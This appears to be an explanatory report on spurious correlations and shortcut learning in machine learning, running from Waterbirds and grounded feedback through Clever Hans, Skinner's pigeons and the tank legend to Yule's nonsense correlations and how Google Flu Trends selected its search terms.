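# Spurious correlations in machine learning and the role of feedback from the real world

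## What spurious correlations and grounded feedback are

Machine learning means fitting a program to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. The fitted program, or model, keeps whatever patterns in the examples raise its score. Some of these patterns are spurious correlations, which are associations that no longer hold when the conditions that produced them change.

The standard illustration is a model that sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. Ducks mostly appear in front of water and woodpeckers in front of trees, so a model can classify most pictures correctly from the background alone. It then misclassifies a duck standing in a wood as a landbird. The bird's body is the core feature, the property of the input that the task is about. The water is a cue, a property that goes with the right answer in training but isn't what the task is about. "Water means waterbird"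 is a shortcut, a decision rule that rests on a spurious correlation, scores well in training and on similar test data, and fails elsewhere. Ducks in woods are a small example of a distribution shift, which is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, turned this example into a dataset, Waterbirds, by combining bird photographs from one collection with backgrounds from another. According to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), the training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of these images. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image model on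 the dataset. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst, was 60.0%. A pure background rule would have scored zero in its worst group, so the model had learned something about birds, though much less than its average accuracy suggests.

### What the training signal contains

Training needs a way to score answers. For each example a loss function turns the model's answer and the correct one into a single number, which is small when the model was confidently right and large when it was confidently wrong. Gradient descent then works out, for each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters), whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, moves all of them a small step in that direction, and repeats. The quantity it pushes down is the average over the training set, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues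 (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write as

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label, $\theta$ the parameters, $n$ the number of examples and $\ell$ the loss. The name for this procedure is empirical risk minimisation. Every example has the same weight, so the 56 waterbirds on land supply about 1.2% of the terms in the sum.

The usual loss for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right answer, so it doesn't depend on why the model assigned that probability. Suppose one model gives a duck on a lake a 99% probability of being a waterbird because of its feet, and another gives it 99% because of the lake. The loss is about 0.01 in both cases, which gives gradient descent no basis for favoring the first model. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, traces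 the problem to the fact that the model receives images and labels but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird. A duck in a wood would separate the two models, because the second might give "waterbird" a probability of 1% and incur a loss of 4.6. But the data must contain enough such ducks to affect the average loss.

The shortcut may not be a mistake if a model is judged by its average performance. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between reliance on a spurious feature and test loss, which implies that such reliance can improve performance on data like the training data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) accordingly attributes the problem to the objective, and suggests that larger scale or simple further training are unlikely to remove it easily.

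Reinforcement learning, the other common way to train a model, replaces the loss with a reward, which is a score for something the model did, such as answering a question or writing a program. Training makes highly scored behaviour more likely. Like the loss, a reward is usually one number, and *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that it captures far less than a written critique would. Some methods do train on critiques, which contain reasons. But the quality of those reasons depends on the critic, and *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that models may learn to follow critiques even when they are wrong.

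### Three sources, and two things that look similar

Some spurious correlations arise by chance. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, give the example of a sample in which air pollution happens to rise and fall with the phase of the moon, a correlation that a new sample would correct.

Other correlations have a common cause. The tidal range and the brightness of the night vary together because both depend on the moon, but lighting up the shore would not move the tide. The correlation between birds and backgrounds is of this kind if a bird's build and abilities determine both where it lives and which class it belongs to. A larger sample of the same world does not weaken such a correlation. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues observe in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when datasets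 grow by orders of magnitude.

The remaining source is the way people selected or recorded the data. If one photographer signs every picture and photographs only waterbirds, the signature predicts the label perfectly but has nothing to do with the birds themselves. In a well-known case from language data, sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, words such as "never" tend to appear with the label "contradiction". *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this link is absent from text produced under more natural conditions. Of the 206,175 such pairs that Sagawa and colleagues used, only 1,521 had both a negation word and a second sentence that followed from the first. More data from the same crowdworkers would repeat the pattern. External validation, which means testing on data from places or times not used in training, can expose it.

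Real datasets mix these sources. Sagawa and colleagues chose the proportions in Waterbirds, so the correlation comes from selection but imitates one produced by a common cause.

An overfitted model has learned peculiarities of its training examples and does badly even on fresh examples from the same source, so the routine test, on a randomly chosen part of the data kept back from training, detects the problem. Geirhos and colleagues use this test to distinguish overfitting from shortcuts, which pass it but fail on data that differ systematically. Correlations from a common cause or from selection lead to shortcuts because they are present in both the training and test portions. Chance correlations can lead to either problem. A coincidence confined to the training portion causes ordinary overfitting, but one that runs through the whole collection before it is split will appear in both portions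 and disappear only in newly gathered data.

Label noise means errors in the gold labels, the reference answers treated as correct. None of the three sources requires label noise. Even if every bird in Waterbirds had the right label, the background would still predict it. Scattered label errors mostly make what a model learns less precise, since they push it in different directions. Coherent errors are more serious because they push the model the same way across many examples. If hurried annotators marked every duck in a wood as a landbird, going by the background would be the best available rule for reproducing their labels, and a model that used it would score well on a test labelled by the same annotators.

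### What "spurious" means

Researchers agree that the duck in the wood is a failure, but they disagree about what makes the correlation behind it spurious. In statistics, the settled meaning of "spurious" is non-causal, which means that intervening on one variable would not change the other. *Probing the Probes* (2025) similarly calls a feature spurious if it predicts a concept but is not causally necessary for it. Bell and Wang reviewed 200 machine-learning papers, 65 of them in depth, and found that the field rarely deals with causes directly. Machine-learning researchers call a correlation spurious because it is irrelevant to the task, because it fails to generalise to unseen data, because a human would not use it, or because using it does harm.

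Some definitions are purely statistical, and these are too broad. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, defines a spurious correlation as one in which the presence of an attribute $a$ changes the probability of a label $y$, so that $P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$. Webbed feet meet that condition for the label "waterbird", just as a water background does. In language research, Gardner and colleagues (2021) had gone further and argued that every correlation between a label and a single input feature, such as a word, is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show how far this departs from the causal view. A word can correlate with a label even when changing the word would not change the label, and it can lack a correlation even when changing it would. Eisenstein concludes that, because nearly every word correlates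 with some label, identifying the correlations that threaten a model's reliability requires knowledge of the subject. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that the label does depend on some of the features called spurious. The word "not", for example, affects a sentence's meaning without determining it alone, so a model that ignored it would be worse.

Suppose a model predicts the tidal range from the brightness of the night. The correlation is spurious on the causal definition, because brightness does not move water. It is sound if the test is stability. Bell and Wang point out that it probably reflects a stable natural phenomenon and could make a fairly good predictor. It looks at least odd by the human standard, because a harbour master would consult a tide table, but it harms nobody.

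From here on, "spurious" has the stability sense given at the start. This sense is practical because anyone can test whether an association holds under different conditions by changing them, while the causal structure behind a set of photographs is usually unknown. Bell and Wang object that if a correlation must hold under every possible change, then all correlations are spurious. So when we call a correlation spurious, we always have to specify the change, such as another hospital, a later year, or ducks away from water. For example, brightness is a reliable guide to the tide on a dark coast, but a spurious one once a city floodlights the beach. The definition also doesn't cover harm. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman follows a correlation that is stable in the present world. There may be good reasons to object to its output, even though the correlation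 isn't spurious in this sense.

### Grounded feedback

A change of conditions exposes a shortcut only if something other than the model determines the right answer under the new conditions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) distinguish rewards based on human prejudgement from grounded rewards. In human prejudgement, an expert judges a model's output before seeing its consequences. Grounded rewards come from the environment, such as a learner's exam results or the measured strength of a new material. People can supply grounded rewards too. Someone who has eaten a cake can report the result, while an expert who has only read the recipe cannot. Silver and Sutton argue for a research programme and report no experiments. They also count "likes" as grounded signals, though these are judgements of an output and are easy to win by pleasing people.

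In this report, "grounded feedback" has the narrower meaning of a training or test signal determined by a measurement or event that neither the model nor its judge controls. An outside check is any single comparison of a model's output with such a measurement or event. The table orders the common signals by how much the real world constrains them.

| Signal | What fixes it | Where it can go wrong |
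|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement | An event and an instrument | The quantity may be only a proxy, an easier stand-in for the one that matters |
| Program execution or proof checking | A machine that applies fixed rules | The rules may cover only part of the task |
| Fixed human label | A person's answer, given before the model's output exists | The person may be wrong, or wrong in the same way each time |
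| Human approval | A person's verdict on the model's own output | An output can please without being right |
| Reward model | A model trained on human preferences to score another model's outputs | It can have shortcuts of its own |
| Agreement with itself | The model's other answers to the same question | Mistakes common to all the answers go unnoticed |

Current work on language models usually uses a coarser division. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) calls a task verifiable if its correctness can be measured against a ground truth, and non-verifiable if the reward has to come from preference models, human feedback or a language model's annotations. A verifiable reward comes from checking an output against a reference answer, a program's execution or a proof checker, so the term covers the second and third rows of the table. The difference between those rows can matter when a task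 has several correct answers. A Sudoku may have more than one solution, so *RLVE* (2025) uses a program to check answers against the puzzle's rules, because comparison with one stored solution would reject other correct answers. Developers also combine both kinds of reward in one training run. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained with verifiable rewards where a ground truth exists and with learned preferences for open-ended writing, although the reward for such writing drops to zero if a check detects an invented reference.

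The order doesn't measure how accurate a signal is on a given day, since a heart-rate monitor can be noisy and a model's agreement with itself can be informative. *Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) compared four language models' self-consistency with their accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found correlations between 0.89 and 0.99. Such correlations make the majority-vote reward appealing. It rewards a model for giving the answer that most of its own samples give, but it gives the same full reward when most of the samples share an error. *ConsistRM* (2026) applies the idea to reward models by training one on its own consistency, without human-annotated training data. Its evaluation still relied on outside judgement, including pairs of answers that people had ranked.

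Models can also learn shortcuts from signals that rank high in the table. Strength tests on metal are as grounded as feedback gets, but if all the metal comes from one furnace, a model trained on the results may learn patterns specific to that furnace. The same can happen with fixed labels, even when every label is correct. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so shape and position predicted the label equally well. The network learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes.

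## The history of shortcut learning

Psychologists observed animals using shortcuts long before anyone trained a neural network. The best-known case is a horse called Hans, who became famous in Berlin around 1904 for answering questions by tapping his hoof. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, believed he had taught Hans to count, calculate, read and tell the date. In September 1904, a commission of thirteen people, including a vet and a circus manager, looked for trickery and found none.

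### Clever Hans

The commission didn't explain how Hans got his answers, but later experiments did. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reports them in *Clever Hans* (1907). He first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans got 8% of 49 answers right when he had to read number cards that nobody else could see, and 98% of 42 right when the questioner knew the number. To test addition, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the tests knowing the answers.

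Hans therefore depended on someone who knew the answer. Pfungst fitted him with large blinders to find out how the information reached him. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst then found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, which prompted Hans to start tapping. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped.

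Pfungst confirmed this by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14, and 26 such trials had similar results. These trials are especially convincing because the cue (the head movement) and the core feature (the number) indicated different answers, and Hans followed the cue.

The book also describes several checks that nearly led to the wrong conclusion. Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials with them Pfungst couldn't tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. Hans got 72% of these doubtful trials right, against 24% of the 25 in which he definitely couldn't see. Anyone who counted the doubtful trials as blindfolded, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans could answer about half the questions without seeing anyone. In another series, nobody was supposed to know the weekdays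 of the dates Hans had to identify, but he got 4 of 14 right. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and later said he had known those four.

Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions that people only spoke inwardly. He tested this by blocking the supposed sound, for example by closing his nose and mouth or by putting padded muffs on the horse's ears. Hans was wrong in 95% of the 20 trials with the sound blocked and right in all 28 trials without an effective block. The experiment was controlled and fairly careful, but von Osten asked the questions himself, knew which result his theory required, and unknowingly produced it. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave some correct answers even with the sound blocked.

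### Pigeons fed by a clock

The signal that Hans followed was correlated with the right answer. Skinner, in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), studied what happens when reward does not depend on behaviour. He kept pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight and put each in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock presented food for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One turned anticlockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

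Skinner attributed the habits to coincidence. A bird happens to be doing something when food arrives, so it does that thing more often, which makes it more likely to be doing it when food next arrives. After he turned off the food, one bird made more than 10,000 sideways hops before it stopped. The hopping came back when he restarted the clock, but after he stopped and restarted the food once more, the bird took to walking about the cage instead, which fits the idea that chance selects the habit. Skinner also noted that a pigeon's behaviour 15 seconds after a meal isn't random, so a clock set to 15 seconds in effect rewards a limited set of actions.

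That caveat proved important when Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) repeated the procedure with four pigeons for *The "Superstition" Experiment*. They recorded what each bird did in every second between meals, with food coming either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Soon after eating, the birds circled, flapped or walked along the wall, and these "interim activities" varied from bird to bird. As the next meal approached, each bird switched to a "terminal response" and kept it up until the food came. In all four birds, the terminal response eventually became pecking at the wall around the food opening.

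Coincidence doesn't explain this well. The interim activities rarely occurred close to the arrival of food, so food had little chance to reward them. One bird spent its first seven sessions mostly with its head in the food opening, and accidental reward should have strengthened that habit. In the eighth session it switched to pecking, which it had not done in any earlier session. Staddon and Simmelhag also made food depend on pecking a key for some of the birds, and this barely changed the overall pattern. They concluded that the expectation of food produces behaviour associated with feeding, and that reward then selects among the behaviours the situation has already produced.

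*The Basis of Superstitious Behavior* (Timberlake and Lucas, 1985) reported evidence against this account as well as Skinner's. The study began with four pigeons fed every 15 seconds in a larger chamber. All four behaved almost identically, which counts against Skinner. Within the first two sessions they were bobbing their heads, stepping from side to side and bumping the wall with their breasts. None pecked the wall, as would be expected if the terminal response were simply the pigeon's reaction to food brought forward in time. When Timberlake and Lucas moved the food hopper to the middle of the floor, pigeons circled it as if foraging on the ground. The researchers did see pecking in some strains of pigeon and after long training, which may explain part of the disagreement. They thought the birds were falling back on patterns typical of a pigeon looking for food.

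Accidental reward may still affect the details of the behaviour, since Timberlake and Lucas could modify it within limits by making food depend on it. But the usual lesson of the experiment, that a learner will form a habit from pure coincidence, is too simple. When reward carries no information about behaviour, the learner's actions seem to depend heavily on tendencies it already had. Researchers faced the same question again when they trained language models on random rewards.

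### The neural network that learned the weather

The most famous story about shortcuts in machine learning is probably untrue. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version, the US Army wanted a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of them. It classified the other half perfectly, but in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the trees alone on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

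Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many versions of this story and found that they contradict each other. The tanks appear in sunshine in some versions and under cloud in others. Depending on the version, the network is meant to distinguish tanks from empty forest, American tanks from Russian ones, or real tanks from plywood copies. It may instead rely on the angle of the shadows or, in the version told by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, on how the film was developed. People who tell the story cite one another or give no source.

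Readers of a LessWrong post, *machine learning and unintended consequences*, found no written version of the tank story older than the one in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992), which already calls it a "legend". The computer scientist Edward Fredkin later wrote to the post's author that the story came from him. By his account, he attended a talk in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which someone described training a network to find tanks. He stood up and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. *Detecting Tanks* gives further reasons for doubt, such as that nobody who worked on the project has come forward to correct the record. It also names a 1964 paper by Kanal and Randall that might describe the original research.

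There is reasonable evidence that somebody trained an early network on pictures of tanks and that Fredkin suggested an alternative explanation, though the evidence for his remark is his own memory decades later. There is no known evidence for the failed Pentagon test or the discovery about the weather. Branwen also argues that the original researchers built their dataset in a way that avoided the problem. Fredkin's guess seems to have become a finding because people who repeated the story added a test that would have confirmed it.

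Branwen also quotes a less famous story from Minsky that is more likely to be true. A friend in Italy had trained a perceptron, an early kind of neural network, to tell scores of Bach chorales from scores of chorales by conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and noticed that one set had whole notes in a bottom corner of the page where the other had quarter notes. The friend checked and agreed that the machine was using this difference. Minsky told the story in 2011, long after the event, but he was describing something he had seen himself.

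### Findings in image and language models, 2016 to 2019

Better-documented cases came once neural networks were in wide use. One of the best known is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, though it is often misdescribed. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*, deliberately built it with this flaw to test whether people could spot the problem with the help of LIME, a method that indicates which parts of an input led to a prediction. After seeing the explanations, almost all of the participants identified the snow, and their trust in the classifier fell sharply. This is evidence that explanations can reveal a shortcut to people, but it doesn't show how often shortcuts arise unintentionally. Branwen found that by 2017 a writer was already retelling the demonstration as an accidental failure, much as had happened with the tanks.

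Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found an unplanned case in which an image classifier recognised horses partly from a source tag, a line of text on horse pictures in the dataset that named where the photograph came from. The ordinary test could not reveal this because the test pictures had the tag too. The researchers found it by examining which parts of the images contributed to the classifier's decisions.

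Another way to expose a shortcut is to make the cue and the core feature point to different answers, as Pfungst did when he let Hans tap past the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar tests of image models. Standard networks classified a picture with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. Models trained mostly on pictures of cows on grass had trouble recognizing a cow on a beach, and one network described a green hillside with no animals as a herd of grazing sheep.

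In language research, the simplest test for shortcuts was to remove part of the input. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues (2018) found in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a classifier could often pick the right label from the second sentence alone, using clues such as the word "never", which was associated with contradiction. A high score on the full task was therefore weak evidence that a model had compared the two sentences.

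Niven and Kao (2019) tested BERT, a widely used language model of the time, on choosing the statement that completes an argument. BERT appeared to do well, but Geirhos and colleagues report that the presence of the word "not" was enough to find the right choice more often than chance. When Niven and Kao removed such cues from the dataset, BERT's performance fell to chance. This indicates that BERT's success had depended on a shortcut, which is a stronger result than Gururangan and colleagues' finding that one was available in the data.

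### How the phenomenon got its name

By 2020 researchers had described many such cases, but under different names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the Clever Hans effect. Geirhos and colleagues proposed "shortcut learning" as a common term. They also sorted decision rules into four nested levels by how widely each rule works. The table applies these levels to a network they trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons.

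| Level | Where the rule works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All possible rules | Perhaps nowhere | Answer "star" if the picture has a white pixel |
| Training solutions | On the training pictures (overfitted rules get no further) | Memorise every picture |
| Ordinary test solutions | On new pictures of the same kind as well (shortcuts get no further) | Use the position of the shape, or count white pixels |
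| The intended solution | On pictures that differ systematically as well | Use the shape itself |

Counting white pixels worked because the moons were smaller than the stars. Varying the sizes would expose that rule, but a network that relied on position would still pass. So a test on different data exposes only the shortcuts whose cues it changes, and passing one test doesn't put a model in the last row.

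Geirhos and colleagues argued that shortcut learning is common to learning systems in general, including animals and people. Comparative psychologists call it "unintended cue learning". In one of their examples, rats seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, although rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and they could no longer navigate the maze once the experimenters controlled for odour. The evidence for this story is a conversation in the early 1990s, which the researcher confirmed by email in 2019, so it is much weaker than Pfungst's tables. A better-established parallel is the blocking effect. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn that a second, equally reliable signal also predicts food.

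In education, the corresponding term is "surface learning". A student who memorises a chapter can do better in a multiple-choice exam than one who has tried to understand it, and has no reason to study differently while the good marks continue. Research on assessment suggests that essay questions discourage memorising because it tends to fail on them. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that in machine learning, too, changing the exam changes what gets learned. The analogy is imperfect because a student usually knows what sort of exam is coming and prepares for it, whereas a model responds only to its training signal. A harder test therefore changes the model only if developers change the training in response.

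They recommended treating failures in different fields as instances of one problem, interpreting results cautiously, routinely testing on systematically different data, and studying what makes a rule easy to learn. For interpretation, they adapted a principle that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan set out in 1903 for explaining animal behaviour. Under their version, researchers shouldn't credit a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning is an adequate explanation. One way to apply this is to try a crude system that cannot have that ability. If a program can answer questions about a film without access to the film, a good score on those questions doesn't demonstrate an understanding of films.

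Geirhos and colleagues also set three conditions for a good test on different data. The data must clearly differ from the training data, there must be a well-defined right answer, and most current models must struggle. The last condition is sensible for research, because researchers learn little from a test that every model passes. But it favors tests that models fail, so we can't use the scores to estimate how often a model will fail in ordinary use. The tests also go out of date. Researchers had designed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common-sense reasoning, to be hard to solve with shortcuts. When language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers looked more closely and found that it allowed more shortcuts than its designers had expected.

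### Features that people did not intend

The levels in the table depend on somebody's intention, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that the intended solution depends on who is judging. This leads to an objection usually associated with *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). An adversarial example is an image altered very slightly, often invisibly, so that a model misclassifies it. The alterations work by changing fine patterns that people can't see but that really do predict what is in the picture, so the errors don't prove that the model learned nonsense. On this view, the model has found a genuine feature of the world, and the only thing wrong with the feature is that humans don't use it.

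The objection is right that a feature can be unintended without being unreliable. The source tag was both, since a photo can show a horse without having the tag. A fine pattern in an animal's fur might be unintended but still identify the animal wherever it lives. Geirhos and colleagues themselves note that in medicine we may want a model to improve on human judgement, which would be hard if it could use only the features doctors already use.

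An attacker's ability to break the pattern doesn't show that it is spurious. An attacker could also edit out a duck's webbed feet, and nobody would call the feet a shortcut. A person would notice the missing feet, but the change to the fine pattern is invisible. That difference is important if the worry is sabotage, or if a human has to check what the model relies on. It matters much less for whether the model will work on unedited photographs from another country. Testing this requires collecting such photographs and comparing the model's answers with what is actually in them. If the pattern still predicts the animal there, it isn't spurious with respect to that change, however strange it looks to us.

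Surveys since 2024 have moved the concept away from a single human standard. Bell and Wang treat human use of a correlation as only one test among several, and the other surveys address labels given without reasons and critics whose reasons are wrong. Von Osten's horse had a similar problem, because the man who judged his answers was also supplying them.

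## Correlations found by searching unrelated data, and the case of Google Flu Trends

The shortcuts described so far used cues that people had supplied, usually without noticing, such as a source tag or a head movement. Searching can also produce cues, because anyone who compares a target with enough unrelated quantities will find a few that match it closely. A model built on those quantities will seem to work until new data arrive. Statisticians had worked out several ways in which unrelated quantities come to correlate long before computers made such searches easy.

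### Ratios and drifting series

Karl Pearson, one of the founders of modern statistics, gave spurious correlation its name in 1897, in a paper on the measurement of organs. He meant something narrower than the term means now. Udny Yule's textbook, *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, explains it with measurements of three bones. Suppose that someone groups the measurements in threes at random, so that the bones in a group have nothing to do with each other, and then divides the first and the second by the third. The two ratios will correlate, because a small third bone makes both of them large. If $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ are the standard deviations of the three measurements as fractions of their means, the correlation is roughly

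$$\rho \approx \frac{v_3^2}{\sqrt{(v_1^2+v_3^2)(v_2^2+v_3^2)}}$$

which comes to 0.5 when all three vary equally. Measuring more bones would not weaken this correlation, because the division creates it.

In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), Yule examined quantities that change over time. Between 1866 and 1911, the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95. By the usual formula, 46 unrelated pairs of observations should give correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the odds against such a result were many millions to one. Yule nevertheless thought the correlation was meaningless.

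The usual formula assumes that each observation is independent of the one before, which is false for anything that drifts. Suppose you toss a coin every day and keep a running total, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. An early run of heads keeps the total high for a long time, because later tosses add to it instead of replacing it, so over a few weeks the total usually trends up or down. If a friend does the same with another coin, your totals will correlate positively when they trend the same way and negatively when they trend in opposite directions, although neither coin affects the other.

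Yule tested the idea on short series of ten random numbers. The correlations between 600 pairs of these series had a standard deviation of 0.32, as the formula predicts. He then drew numbered counters from a bag and correlated their running totals, and the standard deviation rose to 0.51. In a third experiment, the changes from one term to the next were correlated with one another, so a series that had begun to rise tended to keep rising. More than a third of those correlations were above 0.9 or below -0.9, and the most extreme values were the most common, although the true correlation was zero.

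A longer record doesn't necessarily help. Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that Phillips worked out in 1986 how such correlations behave as the series grow. For running totals like those of the coins, which statisticians call random walks, the standard deviation of the correlation stays at about 0.49 however long the series are. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, show that the same problem affects distance correlation, a more sophisticated measure that ranges from 0 to 1 and detects curved relationships as well as straight ones. In 2,000 simulated pairs of walks with 5,000 steps each, it averaged 0.50, compared with 0.025 for the individual steps that made up the walks. Shuffling the order of one series, a common way to test whether a correlation is real, is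 misleading here because it destroys the drift that produced the correlation, so the original looks exceptional by comparison. Zhu and Xie prove that, as the walks get longer, this test becomes almost certain to classify unrelated walks as related.

### The best match among many candidates

Yule compared two series at a time. Searching adds a different problem, which arises even when every observation is independent. Suppose that a target has $n$ independent measurements and that $p$ candidates have nothing to do with it. For data that follow a bell curve, the chance that a given candidate has a correlation stronger than $r$, in either direction, is roughly $(1-r^2)^{(n-2)/2}$. The number of candidates expected to exceed $r$ is $p$ times this chance, and the best match should lie near the value of $r$ at which that number is one:

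$$p\,(1-r^2)^{(n-2)/2} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r \approx \sqrt{1-p^{-2/(n-2)}}$$

The table gives results for searches of 100 candidates and of 50 million, the number Google searched to build Flu Trends.

| Independent measurements | Best of 100 candidates | Best of 50 million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,152 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 128 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

These figures are approximate because the formula for the chance leaves out a slowly varying factor. Including it would lower the figures for 50 million candidates from 0.17 to about 0.16 and from 0.93 to about 0.91. The figures agree with published theory. When $n$ is large, the formula reduces to $\sqrt{2\ln p/n}$. *Necessary and sufficient conditions for the asymptotic distributions of coherence* (Shao and Zhou, 2014) gives a larger value, $2\sqrt{\ln p/n}$, for the strongest correlation among all pairs of $p$ variables,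 because there are about $p^2/2$ pairs to search. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (2015) treats the case of a single target and gives a limiting distribution for the best match that adapts to different values of $n$ and $p$.

A search of 50 million candidates will find a very close match in pure noise when there are 20 measurements, but with 1,152 the best match will be too weak to use for forecasting. Weekly data, though, rarely contain as many independent measurements as weeks. A week's flu level, for example, is close to the previous week's, so it adds little new information. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) cites a result for independent series that drift but keep returning to their average. The variance of their chance correlations is inversely proportional to the speed of return.

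A common rule of thumb expresses this as an effective number of measurements, $n(1-ab)/(1+ab)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the correlations between neighbouring weeks in each series. If both are 0.9, then 128 weeks count as about 13 independent measurements. The best of 50 million unrelated candidates would then have a correlation of about 0.98 instead of 0.50, though the rule is least reliable for such extreme matches.

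Seasons can also produce correlations that aren't due to chance. Suppose flu and searches for basketball scores both follow the same winter curve, and this curve accounts for 80% of the variation in each. Their correlation will be about 0.8 even if the rest of their variation is unrelated. Ten more ordinary years of data would only make us more certain of the correlation. Only a year in which flu doesn't follow its usual winter pattern can show that these searches aren't a sign of flu.

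### How Google chose the search terms

Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate flu activity from what people searched for. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness, but its reports lagged by one to two weeks, while search data were available after about a day.

In *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) took the 50 million most common searches in the United States between 2003 and 2008 and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches. They then tested every search separately as a predictor of the CDC's flu figures, without using any information about which searches concerned flu. They had 128 weeks of official data for each of nine regions. In each region, they fitted a model to 96 of the weeks and measured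 its correlation with the official figures in the other 32. They did this four times, so that every week was used once for testing. A search's score was in effect its average correlation over all 36 tests. This gave some protection against coincidence, because a term that matched one region by luck was unlikely to match all nine.

They combined the highest-scoring searches into one quantity and fitted a simple equation:

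$$\operatorname{logit}(P) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \operatorname{logit}(Q) + \varepsilon$$

Here $P$ is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the share of searches that used the chosen terms, $\varepsilon$ is the error, and $\operatorname{logit}(x)$ means $\ln(x/(1-x))$. The coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ relate the share of searches to the share of visits. Ginsberg and colleagues estimated them from all 1,152 points, one for each of the 128 weeks in each of the nine regions.

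The list of top searches shows that searches unrelated to flu can track it closely when they follow the same seasonal pattern. The top 45 were all related to flu, but 19 of the next 55 were not, including some about high school basketball and, in 81st place, "oscar nominations". Those 19 made up more than half of the search volume in that group of 55.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues wrote the best-known critique of the system, *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014). They write that the developers weeded out search terms such as those about high school basketball, and they call this method ad hoc. Their description suggests that someone removed the terms by hand, but the original paper describes an automatic cut. Ginsberg and colleagues tried lists of different lengths and kept the top 45 searches because that list best predicted weeks left out of the fitting. The basketball searches ranked too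 low to be included.

The automatic cut is better than picking terms by hand, since it relies on measured data instead of someone's sense of what looks odd. But it couldn't separate terms related to flu from terms related to winter, because the CDC reported nothing outside the flu season, and so all the weeks used for fitting and testing fell within it. Ginsberg and colleagues kept back 42 weeks from March 2007 to May 2008 for the final test, and the model's estimates for them had an average correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. This tested the model on later data, but only on another ordinary flu season. The system also published estimates for the summer, which nobody had been able to check.

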